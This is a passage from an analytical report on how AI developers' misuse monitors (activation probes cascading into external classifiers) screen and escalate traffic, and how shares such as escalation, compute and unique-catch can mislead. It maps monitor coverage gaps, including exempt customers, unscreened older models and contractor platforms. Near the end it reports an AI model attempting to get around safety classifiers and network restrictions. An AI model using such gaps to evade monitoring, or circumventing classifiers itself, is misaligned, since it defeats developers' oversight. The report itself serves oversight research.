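The count covers one area of misuse on one model from one developer. A monitor for cyber misuse might escalate a very different share, since legitimate security work closely resembles an attack. The month also includes the end-of-year holidays, when offices and universities probably send fewer requests. Anthropic collected and reported the figures itself.

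The probe may not have screened all traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

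The shadow deployment took place within those eleven months. If the same setting applied to the new system, its count leaves out this traffic. Customers' requests are separate, so the omission would not necessarily change the 5.5% figure for them. But it shows that a developer can be wrong about how much of its traffic its monitors cover.

The most important missing figure is the number of true violations. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the 500 flags per million exchanges were correct, or how many of the 945,000 exchanges that the probe didn't escalate were harmful. The flag rate alone doesn't show what share of weapons requests the system caught.

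A later review could give a rough estimate of how many violations the probe missed. When Anthropic investigated the gap on its feedback platforms, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could run the same kind of check on a random sample of the exchanges that the probe let through, although the reviewing model may miss the same things as the probe.

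### Figures since the shadow deployment

Anthropic has since published several figures for newer models, but none is comparable with the 5.5%. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. One session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 50, and the safeguards triggered once in 5% of sessions, they would trigger in 0.1% of exchanges. The figure also covers several kinds of misuse, and it counts the system's final interventions rather than the probe's escalations. Anthropic deliberately set these safeguards to catch some harmless requests, so a higher trigger rate wouldn't necessarily mean the monitors had become less accurate.

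Fable 5 launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries by sending them to a less capable model. Anthropic updated these safeguards in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced these "fallbacks" by about 85% in testing. The post doesn't give the rate before or after. For the cyber safeguards on the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says only that they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

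Descriptions of the newer systems suggest that probes still screen all traffic. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a probe that reads Opus 5's activations on every request and passes what it flags to a second model. The checks cover files, search results and anything else Opus 5 reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. SC Media describes a similar two-stage system for cyber misuse in Fable 5, but says the classifier makes the final decision on flagged traffic. Either Anthropic stopped blending the two scores or the article simplifies the design, so the 55/45 weighting may not apply beyond Sonnet 4.5.

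The blog ai.rud.is (2026) reproduces coverage percentages from Anthropic's August risk report for language models that check samples of the company's internal traffic. One monitor checks every response that follows extended reasoning in common agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks. Another checks 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds. Coverage of the remaining traffic falls as low as 0.02%. A second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. These monitors don't screen customers' requests for misuse, so their coverage isn't comparable to the probe's.

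Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published an escalation rate for customer traffic. Google's figure, that about 8% of cases are sent to a language model, comes from a test set in which the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

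## Six ways to count the share, and what each would show

The probes' share of Anthropic's monitoring can be measured in at least six ways. The counts from the shadow deployment give three of these shares directly, and a fourth can be calculated with some assumptions about cost. For every million exchanges, the probe scored all of them and escalated 55,000, and the system flagged 500.

| Measure | What to count | What to divide it by | Probe | External classifier |
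|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened share | Exchanges that a kind of monitor scores at least once | All exchanges | 100% | 5.5% |
| Escalation share | Escalations that it triggers | All escalations | 100% | 0% |
| Decision share | Allow-or-block decisions that it makes alone | All allow-or-block decisions | 94.5% | 0% |
| Compute share | Computation that it uses | Computation that all the monitors use | About 0.09% | About 99.91% |
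| Unique-catch share | True violations caught that the system would miss without it | All true violations caught | Unknown | Unknown |
| Domain coverage | Harm areas in which it runs | All harm areas that the developer monitors | One area (weapons) | One area (weapons) |

### Shares that follow from the layout

The two screened shares add up to 105.5% because 55,000 exchanges went through both monitors. The probe's share is 100% because Anthropic put it in the path of every exchange.

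The escalation share is even less informative, because only the probe can escalate in this cascade. It is 55,000 ÷ 55,000, or 100%. With a much looser threshold, it might be 200,000 ÷ 200,000, which is still 100%.

Accuracy doesn't affect either figure. Suppose Anthropic replaced the probe with a random-number generator that escalated 5.5% of exchanges. It would have a screened share and an escalation share of 100%, and it would clear 94.5% of exchanges alone, as the probe does. But it would escalate only about one violation in 18.

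In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier text-only cascade, the small language model triggered every escalation. Replacing it with a probe raised the share of escalations triggered by probes from 0 to 100%, and would have done so regardless of how good the probe was.

The escalation share can fall between 0% and 100% only if two or more monitors can escalate. Suppose a developer runs a probe and a small text classifier side by side on all traffic, and either can send an exchange to a larger classifier. Per million exchanges, the probe flags 30,000 and the text classifier flags 40,000. Both flag the same 15,000, so the larger classifier receives 55,000. The probe's share is 55% if it includes every exchange the probe flagged, 27% if it includes only those the text classifier didn't also flag, and 41% if the overlap is split evenly. The developer could also credit each exchange to whichever monitor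 crosses its threshold first, which would favour a probe that runs at every token over a text classifier that reads the response in batches.

Even with an agreed rule, the developer could raise the probe's share by making it less selective. If the probe picked 60,000 exchanges at a looser threshold, including 20,000 that the text classifier also picked, its share under the most generous rule would rise from 55% to 75%. Almost all of the added exchanges would be harmless, because almost all traffic is harmless.

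### Who decides, and who gets the credit

Of the 55,000 exchanges that the probe escalated, the system allowed 54,500, or 99.1%. An escalation share therefore consists mostly of exchanges in which escalation used some computation but did not change the answer the user got.

The text-only cascade cleared an even higher proportion of its escalations, 99.6%. For every million exchanges, it escalated some 100,000 and flagged about 360. About nine in a thousand of the probe's escalations ended in a flag, compared with fewer than four in a thousand of the small language model's. The additional flags could be mistakes, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily favor the probe.

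The decision share counts only decisions that one kind of monitor makes alone, which is meant to bring it closer to the outcome. The probe alone allowed 945,000 exchanges. Neither the probe nor the classifier blocked any alone, because the system blocks an exchange only if the probe's score passes one threshold and the blend of the two scores passes another. A developer should therefore report the decision share separately for allowed and blocked exchanges. The probe's figures would be about 94.5% and 0%, and an overall figure of 94.5% would hide the fact that it blocked none alone.

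The difference matters more in the two-threshold cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, where the probe can also block alone. Suppose the probe clears the same 945,000 exchanges and blocks the 400 with the highest scores, while a language model blocks 100 of the 54,600 in between. The probe's overall decision share would be almost unchanged at 94.54%, but its share of blocks would rise from zero to 80%. The escalation count would fall by 400 because it would exclude the exchanges the probe blocked, which are the cases in which the probe mattered most.

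The result also depends on which monitor makes the final decision. According to SC Media, the classifier makes that decision for escalated traffic in the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Every block would then be counted as the classifier's, even though it could block only exchanges that the probe had sent it.

The weights in Sonnet 4.5's final score, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, are not a reliable way to divide credit for the 500 flags, because the two logits need not be on the same scale. Dividing the flags by weight would credit the probe with 275. If engineers doubled every classifier logit and halved the classifier's weight to 0.225, every final score and decision would stay the same. Yet the weights, rescaled to add up to 1, would now be 0.71 and 0.29, and the probe's credit would rise to about 355 flags.

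A formula can also account for the logits' different spreads. If the two logits are uncorrelated, each one's contribution to the variance of the final score is its squared weight times its own variance:

variance of final logit = 0.55² × variance of probe logit + 0.45² × variance of classifier logit

If both logits vary equally among escalated exchanges, the probe accounts for 60% of the variance, not 55%. If the classifier's standard deviation is four times the probe's, the probe accounts for about 9%. Any correlation between the logits adds a term that can't be attributed to either monitor alone.

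Anthropic could get a more direct answer from its own logs by recomputing the final scores of the 55,000 escalated exchanges with the probe's logit fixed at its average, then counting how many outcomes change. Doing the same with the classifier's logit would show which monitor had more effect on outcomes after escalation.

### Compute

For the compute share, let p be the probe's operations per token, c the classifier's, and e the share of tokens that reach the classifier:

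compute share of the probe = p ÷ (p + e × c)

In the illustrative figures for Google's Gemma models, a probe uses about 377,000 operations per token and a small external classifier uses about 8 billion. If e is 0.055, the classifier averages 440 million operations per token of total traffic, and the probe accounts for about 0.09% of screening operations.

This assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length, that the classifier reads each of their tokens once, and that the compute figures for Gemma are a fair guide to Claude, whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. McKenzie and colleagues list more layers for the same Gemma model, and more activations in each layer, which together would raise the share to 0.15%. The share would be lower if escalated exchanges were longer than average.

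The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is about 54 billion operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model. Counting those operations as part of the probe would raise its share from 0.09% to more than 99%. A developer has little reason to count them that way, but this choice affects the compute share far more than anything the probe does.

In the text-only cascade, the first stage used about 77% of the total computation. The probe does the same job with a thousandth of the new total, so measuring importance by computation would suggest that the first stage now barely matters.

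### What the system would miss without a probe

None of these figures shows how much misuse a probe catches that would otherwise get through. The unique-catch share is meant to show this:

unique-catch share = true violations that the full system catches but the system without this kind of monitor would miss ÷ true violations that the full system catches

Measuring the unique-catch share requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. In a cascade, simply removing a component doesn't give a useful measurement. If Anthropic took out the probe and changed nothing else, no exchange would reach the classifier, and if it took out the classifier, the system would have no final score to act on. The system would catch nothing in either case, so whichever component was removed would have a unique-catch share of 100%.

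A fairer ablation would compare the full system with two alternatives. In one, the external classifier reads every exchange and decides alone. In the other, the probe decides alone. Anthropic would have to reset the threshold in each so that all three systems block the same share of harmless traffic, because a monitor can always catch more by blocking more. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Reviewers who can't see the monitors' scores read the 500 flagged exchanges and mark the true violations.
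2. Engineers run both monitors on those 500 and on a large random sample of ordinary traffic, without acting on the results.
3. They use the random sample to set a threshold for each monitor working alone.
4. They count how many of the marked violations each monitor would have missed alone.

Suppose the reviewers find 80 violations. The classifier alone would have missed 10, and the probe alone would have missed 15. The probe's unique-catch share is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, and the classifier's is 15 ÷ 80, or about 19%. If no violation is in both groups, either monitor alone would have caught the remaining 55, or 69%. Neither monitor would dominate in this case, although the probe's screened and escalation shares would still be 100%.

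The ablation should also count any violations that the classifier alone would catch but the full system misses because the probe never escalated them. If there were 10, they would offset the 10 lost by removing the probe, and the probe's net contribution to detection would be zero. These violations are much harder to find because they are among the 945,000 exchanges that the probe cleared. If those exchanges contained 50 violations, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one less than half the time. Finding ten would take a sample of about 190,000.

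The result would also depend on how much computation the developer could use without the probe. Having the external classifier read every exchange would take about 18 times as much computation as the cascade. With the same computation as the cascade, the classifier could read only about 5.5% of exchanges. If those were chosen at random, it would miss nearly all the violations, and the probe's unique-catch share would be close to 95%. So for the same amount of computation, adding the probe could catch many more violations, even if the classifier could detect everything the probe does.

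The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than alone in offline tests, which suggests that each would have a unique-catch share above zero. Anthropic says each appears to detect things the other can't, but gives no count for live traffic.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to a full ablation with their text classifiers. Adding the input classifier cut the attack success rate from about 14% to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier accounts for 1.5 of the 13.5 percentage points that the two removed together, a unique-catch share of roughly 11%. The input classifier's share can't be calculated this way because the comparison doesn't include the output classifier alone.

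An ablation can also measure the effect of preference training, which counts of scores and escalations leave out. Sharma and colleagues compared models with and without safety training, with no classifier running. To find what training adds to a complete system, a developer would put a model without safety training behind all the monitors and count the additional attacks that succeed. This would directly address the forecaster's comparison between model internals and preference training.

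### Harm areas with a probe

The shadow deployment covered weapons only. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was introducing probes to flag misuse as Claude generates responses, as part of its response to the cybersecurity risks of newer models. Cyber Security News reported that six probes were released with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage cyber system for Opus 5, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a trained language-model classifier.

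Anthropic's domain coverage is therefore at least two areas, or five if chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are counted separately. Counting probes would be a poor substitute for counting areas, since six probes for cyber misuse still cover one area.

The denominator also depends on how the areas are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and election integrity. If these four were the only other areas, and no probe monitored them, probes would cover two areas out of six, or 33%. Splitting weapons into four types would raise that to five out of nine, or 56%, without any change to the monitors.

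Domain coverage has an advantage for tracking trends because it can rise step by step as a developer adds probes. But it doesn't measure the probes' accuracy, and it gives an area with a handful of violations a year the same weight as one with thousands.

### The choice of denominator

All these calculations use exchanges as the unit. If the probe scores every exchange, its share is 100% in any unit, but the external classifier's share can change a great deal with the unit. If each exchange had an independent 5.5% chance of escalation, a conversation of 20 exchanges would have a 68% chance of at least one escalation, so the classifier would screen part of most long conversations. Real escalations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the 68% figure.

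Counting tokens gives another answer. If escalated exchanges were three times as long as the others, they would contain about 15% of all tokens.

The new system's flag rate of 0.05% is also hard to compare with the original text classifiers' 0.38%, because Cunningham and colleagues counted queries while Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations. If conversations averaged eight queries and none had more than one flag, 0.05% per query would equal 0.4% per conversation. Some or all of the reported 87% drop could therefore come from the difference in units, depending on how long the sampled conversations were and whether a flag at any point in a conversation counted as a refusal.

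Counting accounts instead of requests changes the share even more. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) draws on a year of records from Chutes, a public platform that runs language models. In the study's three one-hour windows, between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts made at least ten requests each, and the ten largest accounts sent 77% to 87% of the traffic. If a platform like this exempted those ten accounts from monitoring, it would screen 13% to 23% of requests but more than 99% of active accounts. Traffic to Claude or Gemini may be less concentrated.

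The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals use its models for legitimate offensive work without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also lists access controls for exemptions among its protections against chemical and biological risks. A probe could still score exempt customers' traffic without blocking it, or it could be switched off for them. If exempt customers sent 50,000 of a million exchanges and the probe scored only the other 950,000, the developer could truthfully report screening 100% of covered traffic or 95% of all traffic.

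Leaving out exempt customers would probably also lower a cyber probe's escalation rate, with no change in its accuracy, because their work is the kind that most resembles an attack.

Other traffic doesn't come from ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. It also describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The 133 million contractor exchanges that The Next Web reported also belong here. A company that claims to screen "all traffic" needs to specify whether that includes tests, contractors and staff.

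Older models raise a similar problem. If a developer puts a probe on its newest model, which handles 40% of its traffic, and leaves text classifiers on the rest, probes screen 100% of that model's traffic and 40% of the company's. A figure for the newest model alone could miss the traffic that matters most. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It credits strong cyber safeguards on Mythos, though differences in the number and kinds of users could also contribute.

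The definition of a violation also changes between models. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A request to do that could therefore count as a violation on Fable 5 but not on Opus 5. Pooled figures would shift as customers moved between the models, even if both monitors stayed the same.

Finally, several probes can score one exchange. If a model had one weapons probe and six cyber probes that all scored every exchange, a million exchanges would produce seven million probe scores and, at a 5.5% escalation rate, 55,000 classifier scores. Probes would account for 99.2% of all scores, compared with 94.8% if the model had only one. Counting each exchange once per kind of monitor avoids this inflation. Each escalated exchange should also be counted only once, because seven probes that each escalate 1% of traffic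 could together escalate anything from 1% to 7%, depending on how often they escalate the same exchanges.

### The case for and against the screened share

Despite these problems, the screened share has advantages. Engineers can count it from logs without judging whether any exchange was harmful, and two people who agree on the denominator should get the same number. It is also hard to inflate by loosening the threshold. A figure below 100% can reveal that some traffic doesn't reach the monitors.

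The screened share also measures real adoption, because a developer that puts a probe in front of all its traffic relies on it in a way that a research demonstration does not. In Anthropic's cascade, the external classifier doesn't check exchanges that the probe clears. If the probe fails on some kind of weapons request, 945,000 exchanges per million depend on the model's own training and any later review by the company. A traffic-weighted total across developers could show how widespread this reliance is.

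Within one company, though, the share can go from 0 to 100% with a single deployment, as the history of Anthropic's paper shows. In another abstract of the paper, apparently an earlier one, Cunningham and colleagues present the text-only cascade as the production-grade system, with a refusal rate of 0.036%. They describe lightweight classifiers that screen all traffic and treat probes as a technique to explore. In the full paper, a probe has replaced the first-stage classifier. The external classifier behind it is still a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, and all blocked exchanges still go through it.

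A small text model placed first gets the same screened share as a probe placed first, even if it does a simpler job. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of an earlier system whose first stage was a fast classifier that only determined whether content was related to biology. If that classifier read every exchange, its screened share was 100%, although it didn't look for harm. Once a probe's screened share reaches 100%, it can't rise, so it would be the same in 2028 whether the probe was catching most violations or almost none.

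## What AI developers have said about the monitors they run

Developers describe their monitors mainly in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's testing and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI mention probes in their system cards, while Google describes its probes in a research paper. These documents explain fairly well how the monitors work together but include few counts of live traffic. Some of their percentages could be mistaken for the share of traffic that probes screen.

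### Anthropic's cyber safeguards

Anthropic released six cyber probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The probes flagged misuse while the model was responding, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic isn't known to have published how much traffic they flagged. It is also unclear whether a flag blocked the response, only added a line to a log, or did something in between.

Anthropic gave a fuller description in June, when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. In their system card, Anthropic confirms that the cyber safeguards are a cascade. A probe screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a classifier, which decides whether to block the conversation "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". Anthropic describes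 the same design in nearly the same words in the July system card for Claude Opus 5.

According to the two cards, the probe's verdict on Fable 5 still counts after escalation, as it did in the Sonnet 4.5 system. This contradicts SC Media's account, in which the classifier alone makes the final decision. Anthropic's description gives neither the weights nor the escalation rate, so the probe could now have much more or much less influence than the 0.55 it had on Sonnet 4.5.

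The safeguards are meant to block offensive uses of the model, including some that can also serve defensive purposes. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks that the model carries out with software tools, because these tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

A probe is closely tied to one model. When Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a public version of a red-teaming contest on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, Anthropic could use the same external classifier but had to train another probe on Opus 4.8, using the same data. An external classifier reads text, which looks the same whichever model wrote it. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and the activation in the same position in another model can represent something quite different. Each new model therefore needs its own probe, and the escalation rate may differ even if the training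 data and users are the same. This is another reason not to apply Sonnet 4.5's 5.5% to later models.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, it goes to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable 5 get a block and a reason by default, but they can choose the same fallback. A rerouted request can therefore appear in the traffic of both models, and adding up each model's requests would count it twice.

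For Opus 5, Anthropic published charts of how often the safeguards block several kinds of cyber request. For the chart on searches for software vulnerabilities, it took real traffic from what it calls its "monitoring linear probes" and had a language model grade it. This confirms that Anthropic uses linear probes to monitor traffic and shows that it also uses them to find examples worth studying.

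Selecting examples this way can distort the block rate, because requests that the monitoring probes miss never enter the sample. Suppose customers make 100 harmful requests, the monitoring probes pick out 80, and the safeguards block 76 of those. The block rate in the sample is 95%, but if the blocking probe also misses the other 20, the true rate is 76%. The two kinds of probe may have different thresholds or training data, which would reduce the difference between the two rates.

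Another chart shows recall, the share of harmful examples that the safeguards flag. Opus 5's recall is nearly the same as Fable 5's on examples that Anthropic compiled for each category of harmful request. Recall is closer to what a forecaster needs than the share of traffic screened, because a monitor that flagged at random could screen all traffic but would have poor recall. But the chart covers the whole cascade and doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's. A count in Fable 5's card, where the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a hacking benchmark, doesn't separate them either.

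It is less clear what Anthropic's probes cover beyond weapons and cyber misuse. In its overview of Fable 5's new safeguards, Anthropic lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's responses), and work on frontier AI models, but doesn't say which of them begin with a probe. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports tests on 16 areas of its usage policy and notes that the tests left out production safeguards "such as real-time probes". This could mean that probes monitor some of these areas besides weapons and cyber misuse, or it could refer only to the probes already known.

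No escalation rate is known for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

### Fable 5's safeguard on frontier model development

Anthropic originally planned for one of Fable 5's safeguards to use model internals to change responses rather than to detect misuse. It was concerned that Fable 5 might help other companies build powerful AI systems without equivalent safeguards, so it wanted to limit the model's help with a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train frontier models.

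The revised system card no longer includes the original description, but several people quoted it in June. According to the passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, Fable 5 would still respond, but Anthropic would make the response less useful through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without switching to another model or telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The quotation in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* matches Willison's, and Fortune (2026) also reported the 0.03% figure.

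Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often added to the model for the purpose, and leaves the rest alone. A steering vector acts on the activations directly. It is a list of numbers that the system adds to them while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

Suppose the activations at one token are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the steering vector is −1.0, 0 and 1.0, and the strength is 0.5. Steering adds 0.5 times the vector to the activations, giving 1.5, −1.0 and 1.0, and the model computes the rest of its response from these. A linear probe would read the original activations without changing them. Both methods use model internals, but a count of what probes screen or escalate would not include steering.

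Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. As Fortune summarised their complaint, people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. Anthropic defended the safeguard by saying that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that it least wanted to help the companies most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic soon told WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction entirely. The card's list of changes is dated 11 June, two days after release. Anthropic now describes a classifier that, like Fable 5's other new safeguards, triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

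The 0.03% was a forecast of how much traffic the safeguard would change, not how much it would screen. To find about 300 relevant requests in every million, Anthropic would have had to check far more than 300, and probably all of them. It isn't known whether a probe would have done the checking. Of the three methods Anthropic named, only steering acts directly on activations. Anthropic didn't estimate how often it would use each method, so the share of traffic it planned to steer could have been anything up to 0.03%.

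By this estimate, the safeguard changed a small share of all traffic, but it could have changed a large share of some customers' requests. If all the affected requests came from organisations that together sent 0.1% of traffic, it would have changed 30% of their requests. If those organisations sent 3% of traffic, it would have changed 1%.

In its revised description of the safeguard, Anthropic gives no new estimate, saying only that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The old figure may not apply to the new version, since Anthropic changed what happens to requests that trigger the safeguard and could also have changed which requests trigger it.

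The reversal is weak evidence about whether steering works. Anthropic gave no technical reason for the change, and it could have kept steering while telling users about it. A fallback was probably simpler, because Anthropic already used one for other safeguards and could easily explain it to users. The episode also shows that counts based on announcements can quickly go out of date. A forecaster listing production systems that act on activations might have added this safeguard on 9 June and would have had to remove it on 11 June.

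### Google's probes in Gemini

Google's public account of its probes comes from Kramár and colleagues, who report that their findings informed the misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say what share of traffic those probes screen or escalate. No such figure is known, even from Google's later model cards or its reports under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models.

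The paper's experiments can't fill this gap, because Google may have used different probes, thresholds or harm areas in the deployed system.

The most important unknown is whether Gemini's probes can block a request on their own, as the probe in the tested cascade could. If so, they have more control over which requests are blocked than Anthropic's probes do, even if both screen the same share of traffic.

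### OpenAI, from a topic filter to activation classifiers

OpenAI's earlier monitor for biological misuse had two tiers, and both read text. The first was the fast topic classifier that Cunningham and colleagues mention. If it flagged content as related to biology, a second model that used more compute examined it. A student's question about cell division could therefore trigger an escalation, just like a question about a dangerous virus. The escalation rate of such a monitor mostly reflects how often people ask about biology.

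OpenAI added probes in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models that includes the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol and Terra run with new activation classifiers that focus on "sensitive domains" and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. OpenAI's September account of Astra's safeguards mentions these classifiers only for cyber abuse. The card's wording could also cover biology, since OpenAI treats all three models as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity.

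The card's introduction doesn't mention activation classifiers on Luna. If Luna has none, a large share of GPT-5.6 traffic could go unscreened by probes, because cheap models often handle large volumes of routine work. For example, if Luna handles 60% of the family's requests, probes could screen at most the 40% that go to Sol and Terra. OpenAI also lets users who run into the safeguards retry a prompt on a less capable model. As with Anthropic's fallback, the same request could then appear in the traffic of two models, only one of which might have a probe.

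According to NeuralTrust's summary of the card, which gives more detail, the response pauses when an activation classifier detects signs of harmful content, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. If so, the probe triggers an escalation, as in Anthropic's cascade, although the user might notice a delay. It isn't clear whether the probe's score also counts in the final decision.

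According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI also runs a two-tier text monitor on every conversation. A fast classifier looks for cyber or biology content, and a model trained to reason about safety examines what the classifier flags. The card's introduction mentions scanning only "certain conversations" for unsafe outputs. Both descriptions could be correct if the classifier screens everything and the second model examines only the flagged content.

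If NeuralTrust's account is right, Sol and Terra each have two kinds of monitor that can escalate a conversation for a further check. The probes' share of escalations would not be fixed at 100%, as it is by design in Anthropic's cascade, but it could still be misleading. Suppose that in a million conversations the topic classifier makes 80,000 escalations and the probes make 5,000. The probes would account for about 6% of escalations but might still have caught most of the misuse, since the topic classifier's 80,000 would include every ordinary question about biology or computer security.

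In the card's introduction, OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI gives no baseline, so this could be a rise from 0.01% of traffic to 0.1%, or from 0.5% to 5%.

If OpenAI measured both sets of safeguards on the same potentially harmful activity, the ratio means the earlier set blocked at most about 10% of it, since no system can block more than 100%. This limit doesn't apply if OpenAI counted blocks on different traffic or broadened its definition of potentially harmful activity.

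The increase also cannot be attributed to the probes alone. OpenAI says that it improved the safeguards against jailbreaks found by automated testing. It also chose a more cautious setting at launch, which it acknowledges can inconvenience harmless users, so some of the additional blocks may be false positives.

For Astra, the flagship model that followed in September, OpenAI put more work into trained refusals and monitoring across several conversations. The company also made the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI's description doesn't include the share of traffic that the activation classifiers screen.

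Astra also has new monitors that look for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. They check its written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI's description of these monitors doesn't mention activations, so its newest production safeguards don't clearly favour monitoring model internals.

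OpenAI hopes that future models will behave well enough never to trigger these monitors. If the monitors then escalated nothing, training might have worked, or the monitors might be missing bad behaviour. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

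### More figures for training than for probes

Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed figures for how their models behave without monitors. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful prompts in seven languages, without its real-time probes and other production monitors. The model's responses were harmless 96.34% of the time without a system prompt and 98.54% with the Claude.ai system prompt, which contains safety instructions.

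Without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave a harmful response to 3.66% of these prompts, so even perfect monitors could have prevented only those responses. Monitors could prevent many more failures on jailbreaks, where Astra failed 8.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 41% in OpenAI's tests. Opus 5 faced different prompts from the two OpenAI models, so these percentages can't be used to rank the developers. They suggest that monitors matter most against people who are deliberately trying to get past a model's training.

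Safety training may not account for the whole 96.34% either, because a model without it might also give harmless responses to some harmful prompts, for example by misinterpreting the request.

OpenAI has also estimated policy violation rates for ordinary traffic. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took a sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had Sol write a new final response to each. An automated grader then checked the responses against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of Sol's responses would violate its harassment policy.

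The sample included only text-only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2. Within these limits, the forecast has a clear denominator and a known margin of error, which the available statements about probes on customer traffic lack, apart from Anthropic's counts for Sonnet 4.5.

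Someone comparing preference training with model internals therefore has much better data on training. This doesn't show that training has a larger effect. The data may be better only because a developer can test a model's own behaviour before release, while a monitor's escalation rate depends on the people who use the model.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral are not known to have said publicly that they screen customer traffic with activation probes, and no figure is known for the share of traffic any of them screens. They may use probes without announcing it, since a company has little obvious reason to reveal details that could help attackers. An industry-wide total would have to treat their use of probes as unknown, not zero.

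Screening is also hard to measure for the models that Meta and Mistral have released for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to add a probe, and the original developer doesn't see the traffic. No company could count the requests to all the copies.

### "All traffic" as a description of design

Anthropic says in the cards for both Fable 5 and Opus 5 that a probe screens all traffic. The two sentences are almost identical and were published about six weeks apart. They describe where the probe sits in the system. Neither gives a time period, a number of requests or a list of exclusions, so Anthropic could have written both from a diagram of the system without consulting its logs.

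The claim is still credible as a description of what Anthropic intends. In its cascade, only the probe can send an exchange to the external classifier, so traffic that skipped the probe would be screened by neither monitor, which Anthropic has a strong reason to avoid. But actual coverage can fall short of the design, as it did when contractor chats went without biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months.

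Mythos 5 uses the same model weights as Fable 5, so a figure for "all traffic" to Fable 5 would cover only some of the traffic to the underlying model. The passages on the cyber design don't specify whether a probe still scores traffic to Mythos 5 or from customers with exemptions.

Among the published figures, only those from Sonnet 4.5 measure how much live traffic a probe escalated. Anthropic also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from its internal use of Opus 5, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. That figure concerns the model's own conduct, so it doesn't show how often customers ask for help with misuse or how often a probe detects those requests.

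The table separates descriptions of design from estimates and measured counts. "None known" means no figure has been found, though a less prominent document could contain one.

| Developer | System | Date | Role of the probe | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
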